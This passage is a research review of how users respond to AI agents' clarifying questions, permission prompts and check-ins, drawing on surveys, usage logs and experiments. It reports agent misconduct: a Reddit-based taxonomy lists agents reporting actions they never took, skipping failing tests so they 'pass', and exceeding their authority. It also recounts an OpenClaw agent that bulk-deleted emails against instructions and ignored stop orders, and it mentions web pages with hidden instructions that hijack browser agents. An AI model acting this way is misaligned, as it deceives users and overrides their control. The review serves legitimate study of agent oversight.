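*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how real people react to clarifying questions. In the study, 180 people recruited online used a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Each person worked through three scenarios. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

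Every scenario had three firm requirements. In the smart lock scenario, one was that the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it, and either answer was compatible with the deadline. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements, for instance by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers controlled exactly where the mistakes were by assembling the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance and that two of the researchers had checked.

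| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Recommendations followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

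Participants liked the questions. They rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, 91% agreed that they were relevant, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But the effect on satisfaction was modest, less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and only just statistically significant.

The drop in written requests supports the idea that asking early reduces later corrections. Requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%. Answering the questions may also have saved time overall. Participants who had answered them spent about 46 seconds less reviewing each recommendation and filling in the evaluation page, so the whole task was quicker if the two questions took less time than that to answer.

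Some of that saving came from checking less. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a correct recommendation, which spared them needless revisions, but they were also more likely to accept a faulty one. They felt less need to double-check, even though their general trust in the assistant was not clearly higher.

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake in a part they had been consulted on, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might see that choice reflected in the answer and overlook the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or may look less closely at an answer that matches their preference, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

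If an agent starts asking more questions and users push back less, the agent may be doing better work, or users may be missing more of its mistakes. Usage data alone can't distinguish the two, so someone would have to check the work independently.

The experiment probably makes clarifying questions look more useful than they would be in practice. A language model generated three versions of each question, and the researchers kept the one they rated highest. Each task had only two questions, each with two clear options. People who weren't asked received a random choice on each preference, while a real agent could often make a better guess from the conversation or the files.

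Participants also had to answer before they could continue, so the study can't show how many people would ignore a question or give up. They weren't affected by the results either. A developer who comes back after an hour to find that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask a question may be much less satisfied.

Evidence from programmers is thinner. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) followed student software projects over several months. Students rated a "proactive" assistant at 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary version and 3.5 for a third version. But replies fell from 47 in the first survey to 13 in the last, and the study describes the differences as minor. An assistant can also be proactive without asking questions, so the ratings are weak evidence about questions in particular.

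*Curiosity by Design* (2025) tested the quality of a coding assistant's clarifying questions. Student research assistants with two to four years of coding experience compared sets of questions from two systems, without knowing which system had produced which set. The students were judging questions about prepared requests, not waiting for help with their own work, and the researchers had made sure that every request lacked important details. This design can show which system asks better questions, but not whether people prefer an agent that asks questions or one that starts work without asking.

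### What simulated users can show

Several of the best-known tests of agents' clarifying questions replace real users, usually with a language model that has the full task description and answers whatever the agent asks.

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested two systems, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on real programming problems with important details removed. In one system, a single agent did everything. In the other, one part looked for missing information while another wrote the code. The divided system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for the single agent. The divided system performed about as well as agents given full instructions, and it asked few questions on simple tasks.

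*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) divides the handling of incomplete instructions into three skills: noticing that something is missing, asking a question that brings it out, and using the answer. A low rate of questions can therefore mean that the instructions were clear, or that the agent failed to notice they weren't. An agent may also ask a good question and then ignore the reply.

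These tests can show whether answers help an agent finish the job, and a question is worthwhile only if its answer helps. But simulated users don't get annoyed, step away or lose track of their own work. They also have the correct answer ready, while real users may not have thought about the problem yet. An agent that asked 30 questions could therefore score very well even if real users found it unbearable.

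Results also depend on how the simulated user behaves. Raghavendra and colleagues compared their demanding user with a more neutral one that gave the requirements when asked. With the demanding user, the number of exchanges nearly doubled for four of the five models, and four of the five completed fewer tasks. Even this more realistic simulation doesn't measure whether a person would have enjoyed the conversation.

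### Which questions are welcome

The evidence is strongest for questions about a real ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues chose questions whose answers could change the recommendation, and nearly all participants who answered them agreed that they were relevant. They also cite earlier research on search engines in which good clarifying questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them. In the shop session, the question about shipping addresses a real ambiguity because the two answers lead to different prices, whereas naming a variable "discount" or "discountAmount" would not change the price.

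An agent should also ask only when the user is the only practical source of the answer. A developer has to decide how a discount works, but the agent can find out which file contains the checkout page. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tests, some of the best models' first plans covered more than 80% of the requirements that the simulated user hadn't yet mentioned, although the grading of plans may have been generous. Asking about all of those requirements would have wasted a lot of the user's time. An agent would do better to read the files, state its assumptions in the plan and ask about the few points it couldn't settle.

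Offering possible answers to a question probably helps, since choosing is quicker than writing an explanation and the options show what depends on the answer. Every question in Zheng and colleagues' study offered options, each with a benefit and a drawback, so the study can't show how much this format contributed. Options can also mislead if the right answer isn't among them, so people need a way to write their own.

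Zheng and colleagues asked all their questions before the assistant started, when the answers could still shape the whole result and the person was already attentive. That seems sensible for a question such as whether a discount applies before shipping, but the experiment didn't test questions asked partway through. Some ambiguities only appear once the agent has begun, and it then has to weigh the risk of a wrong guess against the disruption of interrupting the user.

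Even when users welcome a clarifying question, answering it can make them worse at catching mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should check their own work more carefully in the areas they have asked about, because users are less likely to check there. After the developer answers the question about shipping, for example, the agent could test the other discount code rules, including whether expired codes still work.

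## Do higher stakes make users want more check-ins?

Developers say they want more check-ins when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. But those who work on systems where a failure could injure someone are more likely than other developers to say they approve an agent's actions without looking closely. The evidence is hard to interpret because most studies compare kinds of work, and the same kind of work can have high or low stakes.

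### When developers want the agent to ask

The most detailed evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They received 492 submissions through social media posts and referrals, and 91 through Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. They kept 203 of these 583 submissions. They first removed 122 for reasons such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots. Then they dropped 251 that took less than 13 minutes, about half the time pilot participants needed. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

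The time limit may have removed some honest people who answered quickly, and it affected only the social media group. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the screening probably didn't cause them. Half of the remaining developers used agents every day, and 32% worked on safety-critical systems, whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

Of these developers, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and nearly as many (57%) wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. A small survey in *Hedwig* (2026) also suggests that people want check-ins for reasons besides risk. Of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and only two preferred them solely when something risky or unexpected happened.

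People tend to want check-ins that match the failures they have seen. Wu and colleagues asked 196 developers why they step in while an agent is working and when they want it to pause. They tested 70 pairs of answers for associations and found 14 clear ones.

| Reason for stepping in | Check-in wanted | Developers who gave this reason | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
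| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
| It used too much time or money | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Some of this may come from people choosing similar-sounding answers to both questions. But someone who has paid for a runaway session would plausibly want a warning before the next one.

Dangerous commands don't fit the pattern. Only 34% of developers reported stepping in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and having done so didn't clearly predict any of the check-ins they wanted. Developers may want to be asked before critical changes as a precaution, even if they have never lost a database.

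### Does autonomy depend on the developer or the activity?

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they give their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). A rating of 4 or 5 counted as high autonomy. More developers gave agents high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%) than for security and compliance (39%) or planning (34%). Developers seem to be responding to stakes, since a bad plan or a security hole usually does more damage than a bad test.

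However, developers disagreed a lot about every activity. Even in testing, 12% supervised the agent closely, and even in planning, 13% let it work independently. The researchers used a statistical model to split the variation in ratings into three parts:

- 27.6% came from differences between developers, because some people give more autonomy across the board.
- 2.1% came from differences between activities, because some activities get more autonomy from everyone.
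- 70.3% remained unexplained by either.

The variance between developers was about thirteen times the variance between activities (27.6 ÷ 2.1), but this ratio exaggerates the gap because variance is measured in squared units. The typical difference between developers was about 3.6 times the typical difference between activities (the square root of that ratio).

Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. That is possible, but the 2.1% doesn't show it, because the same activity can have high or low stakes. "Testing", for example, includes testing a hobby game and testing the software in an insulin pump. A developer who works only on insulin pumps faces high stakes in every activity, so any extra caution would count as a difference between developers rather than between activities.

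The 70.3% can also include people's responses to stakes. Suppose one developer gives the agent a 4 for testing and a 2 for planning, because a bad plan would waste months. Another gives it a 2 for testing and a 4 for planning, because the tests protect patients. Each developer and each activity averages 3, so the model would put all of the variation in the remainder, even though both developers adjusted strongly to the stakes.

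The remainder also includes measurement error, so it doesn't measure how much people adjust either. A better test would have each developer rate the same activity twice, once for a throwaway prototype and once for a live system. The product may also limit how much people adjust. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, so a developer who wants closer supervision for one risky step may have to accept it for every other step.

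### What Microsoft developers would accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The answers therefore describe what developers would accept rather than what they do now. They emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and kept 448, discarding the rest mostly for lack of usable text answers.

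Three language models then placed each answer on a five-level scale, with disagreements settled by majority vote. At level 1, AI plays no part. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it does the work but needs approval before the result takes effect. At level 4 it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it works with minimal human involvement. The models' ratings closely matched those of two researchers who checked a sample.

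Developers accepted level 3 at most in 74% of the answers, level 4 in 10%, and level 5 in 16%. Most were therefore happy for AI to do work but wanted to approve the result.

Developers' willingness to accept more autonomy clearly varied with the type of work. Choudhuri and colleagues compared the odds of accepting more autonomy for each type with the odds for ordinary development work, so an odds ratio below 1 means that people accepted less. The ratio for design and planning was 0.42, which fits the idea that people are more cautious about serious mistakes. One developer warned that "misalignment here can derail entire projects". The ratio was even lower (0.33) for a group of activities that included mentoring, learning and communication, but that had less to do with harm. Many developers thought that people should do these things.

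Developers accepted more autonomy for "Quality & Risk" work than for development (1.67), possibly because this category includes generating tests and scanning for security problems, where AI often adds an extra check. If a scan misses a bug, the developer may be no worse off than without the scan. Many of the same developers still wanted to approve code reviews and security assessments before new code was merged. Combining testing and security seems to hide a real difference, judging by Wu and colleagues' separate figures for the two.

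The study's closest measure of personal stakes is how accountable people felt for a task, and its effect was small. It didn't clearly predict the overall level of autonomy, but people who felt more accountable were slightly less willing to move from level 2 to level 3, where AI starts producing the work (odds ratio 0.82). If a developer had an 80% chance of accepting that step, feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower it to about 77%.

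The next step, from required approval to an optional veto, is closer to the question of whether people want check-ins. The estimate for accountability at this step was 0.91, which is too uncertain to rule out no effect. It is also so close to the estimate for the previous step that there is little evidence that accountability matters at one step but not the other. Developers who enjoyed a task and identified with it were clearly less willing to give up approval (0.78), while those who found a task demanding were more willing (1.20). So some people want to be consulted because they like the work, regardless of the stakes.

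The odds of giving up required approval were also higher for people who were more comfortable with risk (odds ratio 1.46) or had more AI experience (1.29). The measured factors, including the type of work, together explained only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. As in Wu and colleagues' survey, much depends on the person, for reasons that weren't measured. One reason could be the stakes of the product each person works on.

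### The same people on different tasks

Giving the same people several tasks better separates their general attitudes from their response to each task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send emails. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

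The average was 4.65 for a task in which the agent emailed a professor, but only 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, even though the researchers considered this the task with the highest stakes. The other three tasks averaged between 2.50 and 2.85. These students' tolerance for being asked varied by task.

Pochampally and colleagues think the difference is that an email reaches another person and can't be unsent, whereas the students could check the assignment file before submitting it. People may care more about whether they will get a chance to catch a mistake than about how bad it would be. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

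But the agent had sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students discovered this before giving their ratings. The surprise may have raised the score. The students also rated the email as the agent's least successful task. With only one email task, the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility, visibility to others and a disappointing result.

### Stated caution and reported practice

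Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, which was their most common safeguard. Yet 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. People are more careful with some risky actions than with others. The share who often approve an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

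Careful code reviewers did only slightly better than other developers, at 61% compared with 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in each file, were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands.

Surprisingly, the developers with the most reason to be careful reported reviewing agents' actions less closely. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none (odds ratio 3.02).

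Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant found a similar gap. The 35 people who wrote their own permission rules mostly chose "ask", but 33 of them then approved at least one action outside the task.

### Why might people at greater risk check less?

Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to click through. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76, so heavier use by these measures explains little of the association. But the survey didn't count prompts, and two people who both use an agent daily may see very different numbers of them.

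Careless approval could also lead users to discover problems. Someone who lets an agent read secret files is more likely to find a password in its code later, and would then count as aware of a problem. The survey asked about both at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

The answers are also self-reported. Developers who know about incidents may be more likely to notice and admit their own shortcuts, while others overestimate how careful they are. Some people may also choose high answers to every question. Excluding the 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action didn't change the association, but this removes only the most obvious cases.

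Approving without a close look can also be reasonable. A developer of medical software may run the agent on a copy that contains no patient data, with several reviews before anything reaches a hospital. However, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with more safeguards.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that people might watch the agent work instead of studying each prompt, and 57% of their respondents said they watch its output and step in when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It reports on 2025 interviews with 17 experienced users, who rarely monitored agents in real time and mostly didn't set out to read the agent's reasoning. They put more effort into planning and splitting up tasks beforehand. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so their habits may not be typical, but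 the interviews suggest that developers who say they watch an agent may only glance at it occasionally.

Pressure and fatigue probably explain part of the gap. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 70% said they watch agents more closely when the work is important or risky. But important work often has a deadline, and deadlines, as mentioned earlier, make people less careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more tiring were somewhat more likely to report doing this.

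No single explanation has strong support. A study that recorded how long people spent on each prompt and what each action could damage would be far more informative than another survey. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command measured behaviour directly, but its testers had nothing of their own at risk.

### Complexity is not the same as stakes

In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. This doesn't show that people pay less attention as the stakes rise, because complexity measures how hard a task is, not how much harm a mistake would do. Changing one line of the online shop's code is simple, even if that line sets the price of every product. Writing a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, can be harmless if nobody uses the result.

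The 87% and 67% are also upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. The figures partly reflect how companies designed their agents rather than what users wanted.

To study stakes more directly, Anthropic had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if something went wrong) and autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working), then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. The scores are useful for comparing groups but have no precise meaning by themselves.

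| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Apart from the first row, the riskier actions in the table involve less autonomy. But Anthropic picked these examples for being extreme in either risk or autonomy, which can create the appearance of a tradeoff between the two. It also suspects that many of the riskiest groups, including attempts to steal data, are security tests rather than real attacks.

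Few of the groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. This could mean that people supervise risky actions more closely, or that risky actions are rare. For example, if 5% of groups were risky, 20% were highly autonomous, and the two traits were unrelated, only 1% would be both. To show that people respond to stakes, researchers would need to compare human involvement in risky and harmless actions of similar complexity.

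Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked permission only before those would stop about once in every 125 actions. That might suit many users, but the agent would miss mistakes that are easy to reverse and still expensive, such as a wrong price that stays on the shop's site all weekend.

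## What do users of browser agents and personal assistants prefer?

People generally say they want a personal agent to ask before it acts for them. Usage records from Perplexity, an AI search company, are loosely consistent with this, because people mostly ask its browser agent to find and summarise things and much less often to book or pay for them. But the large usage studies don't report how often people approve, refuse or ignore requests for confirmation, so there is much less evidence about how well users tolerate check-ins from these agents than from coding agents.

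### Why errands differ from code

A developer can usually undo a bad edit, but a flight may be non-refundable, and nobody can unsend a message the other person has read. Errands also have no equivalent of software tests. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend, the payment goes through and the confirmation email arrives, just as they would for the right one.

Most users of browser agents and personal assistants aren't specialists. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, and found that 55% of agent requests were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. Someone booking a restaurant knows what they want to eat and when, but may not know which button on the site commits them to a deposit. Like novice programmers, these users should therefore find it easier to answer questions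 about the result they want than to decide whether to approve a technical step.

Browser agents also read pages written by strangers, and some of these pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A confirmation request can protect the user from such instructions and from the agent's own mistakes, but only if the user reads it.

### How the products ask

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. For some tasks, such as sending email, the user also had to keep watching the agent. Anthropic's test version of Claude for Chrome, released the next month, asked for permission before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, and kept some of these safeguards even in its autonomous mode.

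According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of about 30 commercial agents, ChatGPT agent asks the user to approve sensitive operations, whereas Comet carries on by itself once the user has started it. The index gives Comet its highest autonomy rating.

### What people say they want

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) asked people to help design an agent that would make household energy choices for them. They liked the idea because few people enjoy comparing tariffs, and one would have been "quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best". At first, though, they all preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. They also worried about who would supply the agent, and an energy company seemed to them a poor choice. That worry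 has no close equivalent in the coding studies, where the agent rarely has a reason to favour one supplier over another.

These were first impressions of an agent that participants had not used over time. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, had 31 people try two real products, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on the kinds of task the industry advertises. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations, and the agents lacked the awareness of their own limits needed to work with a user. An agent that can't recognize its limits will also be bad at choosing when to ask.

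Watching the agent is harder for some users than for others. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) followed one technology expert with low vision who used Comet. The expert saw promise in handing over navigation, but the study lists limited user control among the drawbacks. This is a single case, but it points to a weakness in any design that relies on the user to spot a wrong click on the screen.

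### What people hand to a browser agent

Yang and colleagues had access to hundreds of millions of Comet queries from July to October 2025. They used a model to classify everything that 100,000 users had asked the agent to do. One request could include several tasks. The table compares requests to look for something with requests to take the step that commits the user.

| Type of request | Looking | Committing |
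|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% search | 9.5% book |
| Lodging | 92.9% search | 5.5% book |
| Restaurants | 73.8% search | 25.0% book |
| Goods | 71.9% search | 5% or less buy |
| Services | 54.5% search | 20.2% buy |
| Investments | 75.0% summarise information | 7.8% buy or sell stocks |
| Email | 49.1% search | 9.6% send |
| Jobs | 57.1% search | 65.7% complete an application |

Requests to shop for goods give the best hint that people keep the final step for themselves. Users wanted something added to the cart in 19.8% of those requests, at least four times as often as they wanted it bought.

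The other rows are harder to interpret. Most people who look at flights don't book one, with or without an agent. The percentages also count requests rather than trips. Someone who sends nine requests to search for flights and a tenth to book one has handed over the whole purchase, but only 10% of their requests are bookings. The agent may also have been bad at using checkout pages in 2025.

Job applications and email don't fit the pattern of users being cautious. In 30.6% of email requests, users asked the agent to delete messages or unsubscribe, three times as often as they asked it to send anything. Job applications and these email tasks can be hard to undo, but they are also tedious. People seem willing to hand over a consequential step if it is tedious enough, although they may still have pressed "submit" on the completed job applications themselves.

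The study contains no counts of confirmations, refusals or interruptions. Yang and colleagues suggest that high-stakes or irreversible tasks might need more human supervision, and leave the question to later work.

### How often Perplexity Computer stops, and how often users stop it

Later work studied a different product, Perplexity Computer, a general-purpose agent released in February 2026 that searches, writes code, makes documents and uses outside services. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares it with Perplexity Search, which answers questions. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of nearly identical opening requests, each pair typed by the same person into both products, from 8,357 users between February and May 2026. Matching the requests removes much of the distortion caused by people bringing harder tasks to the more capable tool.

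| Per session | Computer | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 26 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Median running time | 9 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Sessions that paused for the user | 38% | 0.8% |
| Sessions the user stopped at least once | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9%. It requested structured input, such as a form, in 2.3%, and waited for a file in 0.7%. These add up to more than 38%, the share of sessions with any pause, because some sessions had several kinds.

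Sessions in which the agent stopped for the user were about ten times as common as sessions that the user stopped. The study treats the similar stop rates in the two products as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish. Per minute of running time, users stopped Computer about 40 times less often than Search. But people can only stop an agent they are watching, and the study's interviews with 25 users suggest that many weren't watching. They described sending off batches of work, doing something else and checking back later. A low stop rate could therefore reflect trust, inattention or both.

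The pauses may also have replaced some stops, as permission prompts may do for newcomers to Claude Code. We can't tell how often this happened, because the study reports how often Computer asked but not what people answered, how long they took, or whether they came back. Time spent waiting for answers may also have inflated the 26 minutes, which was measured from the user's message to the agent's last response in the turn.

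In sessions that continued, users' next messages showed some dissatisfaction after 10.8% of Computer's responses, compared with 16.6% for Search. The lower rate is a good sign if Computer's users could recognise bad work. However, in a separate sample of 8,000 people, 59% of requests to Computer fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% for Search, so people were using Computer more for work they were less able to check.

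The headline saving, from 269 minutes per task to 36, is weak evidence of how much oversight people want or give, because ten of the 36 minutes are the researchers' assumption about how long a person spends writing the request and reviewing the result. They tested how long these steps could take before the saving disappeared, but they didn't measure how long people actually spent on them.

PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competitor's product. The early users were also disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers. Only 7.9% of the Computer sessions called an outside service through a connector, so most of this evidence is about people having reports and files made, not about errands.

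### Stepping in while the agent clicks

Smaller studies record what happens when users watch the agent work. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows the user each step before the agent takes it, highlights the button or field involved and gives a reason. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can reject the step, or take over the browser and later hand it back.

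They tried it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of practice websites for testing agents.

| | Tasks completed | Steps by the agent | Steps by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone (GPT-4o) | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Agent with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

People stepped in 0.73 times per task, or about once for every nine steps the agent took. They usually did so because the agent was repeating a useless action or had clicked something plainly wrong, such as "Customers" when it needed "Orders". These interventions roughly doubled the success rate. With a much weaker model, the person had to take almost half the steps, and the pair did worse (81%) than the person alone.

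These numbers measure what attentive supervision can achieve, not what users prefer, because the "users" were three of the paper's own authors, who knew the system and were there to supervise it. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so an agent today should need less help on tasks like these.

The five-second window is still an interesting compromise between a permission prompt and an interruption, because an attentive user can approve an action without clicking. But it treats silence as consent, and the user may have looked away. That makes it reckless for paying a bill, though it is reasonable for opening a menu.

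*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) collected 400 web sessions from real users in a dataset called CowCorpus. Their involvement ranged from passively supervising the agent to sharing the task with it throughout. Training models on these sessions made them 61–63% better at predicting when a user would step in. A live agent that used such predictions raised user satisfaction by 36.8%.

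Training would not have helped if people stepped in at random, so there must be some regularity in when they do it. It is less clear that each person has a fixed style, since someone may watch closely while buying a laptop and barely glance at the screen while looking for a recipe. To show that styles are stable, researchers would have to follow the same people for months across different kinds of tasks. The 61–63% is also a relative improvement, so a model that started out poor could improve that much and still interrupt at the wrong time.

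Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues described in 2025, puts more of the user's effort at the start. The user and the agent edit a plan together, and the agent asks for approval before actions that might be hard to undo. In the main test, a language model with extra information played the user. The agent correctly answered 30.3% of a set of difficult research questions alone and 51.9% when it could consult the simulated user, though it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. This suggests that a few well-placed questions can greatly improve accuracy, but a test with a simulated user can't show whether real users would find them annoying.

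The largest experiment with real people is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The researchers varied whether the user took part in planning, execution, both or neither. The assistant worked well when it had a good plan and the user got involved where necessary during execution. But people easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong.

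That casts doubt on the idea that everyday users can approve a plan and then leave. A plan to pay "the outstanding balance" looks fine even if the agent has picked the wrong account. The user may notice the mistake only when the amount appears on the screen, so the agent should arguably check in again just before paying.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures from the user's side. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They excluded general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

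| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action it never took |
| Exceeding or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Working on things outside the task |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding surer than it should |
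| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing a customer's name |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skipping a failing test to make it "pass" |

Two of the failure types are directly about check-ins. In 4.2% of the failures, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on. Complaints about too little asking were therefore more than three times as common as complaints about too much.

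Mittal and colleagues warn against reading such shares as a measure of how often things go wrong, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about yet another needless prompt. So they also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated short scenarios from 1 to 5 for seriousness. Needless asking scored 1.93, among the lowest of all 23 failure types, while bypassing a security control scored highest, at 4.24. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

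Each type had only 14 to 17 raters, and a scenario describes only one needless question. Such questions annoy people largely through repetition, so 1.93 probably understates how annoyed they would be after a day of them. Even so, the ratings suggest that most of these users would rather an agent ask an unnecessary question than act when it should have asked first.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who only thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to recover. Another possible explanation is that people who were badly hurt by a failure stopped using agents, which would have excluded them from a study of frequent users.

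When an agent had exceeded its authority, participants tended to propose changing its permissions. Across all failures, though, people who had experienced one relied more on better instructions and more checking, while people who had only imagined one were more likely to propose changing permissions. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, and in 13.0% of the failures the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In another 11.5%, it departed from the expected course of work, often a plan the user had accepted.

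### When the agent doesn't wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, publicly described an OpenClaw agent deleting emails without permission, as TechCrunch and other outlets reported. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, but not to act without confirmation. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's orders to stop, sent from a phone, had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

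According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait in the process. The user had clearly asked to be consulted and had good evidence from the test inbox that the agent would comply.

A promised check-in that the agent can lose track of may be worse than none, because the user relies on it and stops watching. Keeping the rule outside the conversation prevents this. If the email program blocks every deletion until a person clicks a button, the rule holds even when the agent loses the instruction. The stop command also has to sit outside the conversation and work from wherever the user is likely to be.

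This was a single incident involving an expert who was experimenting with a new tool, so we can't infer from it how often agents break such promises. But it does show that users' tolerance for being asked is linked to their tolerance for watching, because they can safely look away only if the agent reliably alerts them when their input is needed.

### Does the pattern among programmers appear here?

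Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, also wanted to be asked but did not check carefully. The students who tried OpenClaw minded being asked less on some tasks than on others.

Users seem to interrupt Computer less often than Claude Code. The average Computer session had 5.3 requests, so if each stopped session contained one stop, users stopped about 0.7% of requests. Claude Code users interrupted 5–9% of turns. Part of the gap must come from differences between the products, because a developer often sits in front of the terminal while Computer works in the background.

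There is almost no evidence on how experience affects users' preferences. People in the energy study expected to supervise the agent less as their trust grew, but nobody seems to have followed users of a browser agent for long enough to see whether they do. Comet's earliest users sent nine times as many requests to the agent as those who joined at the general release, which could reflect enthusiasm, practice or a more expensive subscription. Evidence on subject expertise is just as scarce. No study here compares, for example, how an accountant and a novice supervise an agent filing a tax return.

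Company logs probably already contain much of the missing evidence. Perplexity knows which sessions included an approval prompt, so it could report how many prompts users accepted, edited or abandoned, and how quickly. Splitting the figures by type of action would make them more useful. If people approve a £1,500 holiday as quickly as a £15 taxi, the confirmation step isn't protecting them much, even if they say they want it.

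## When do users of research agents want to be consulted?

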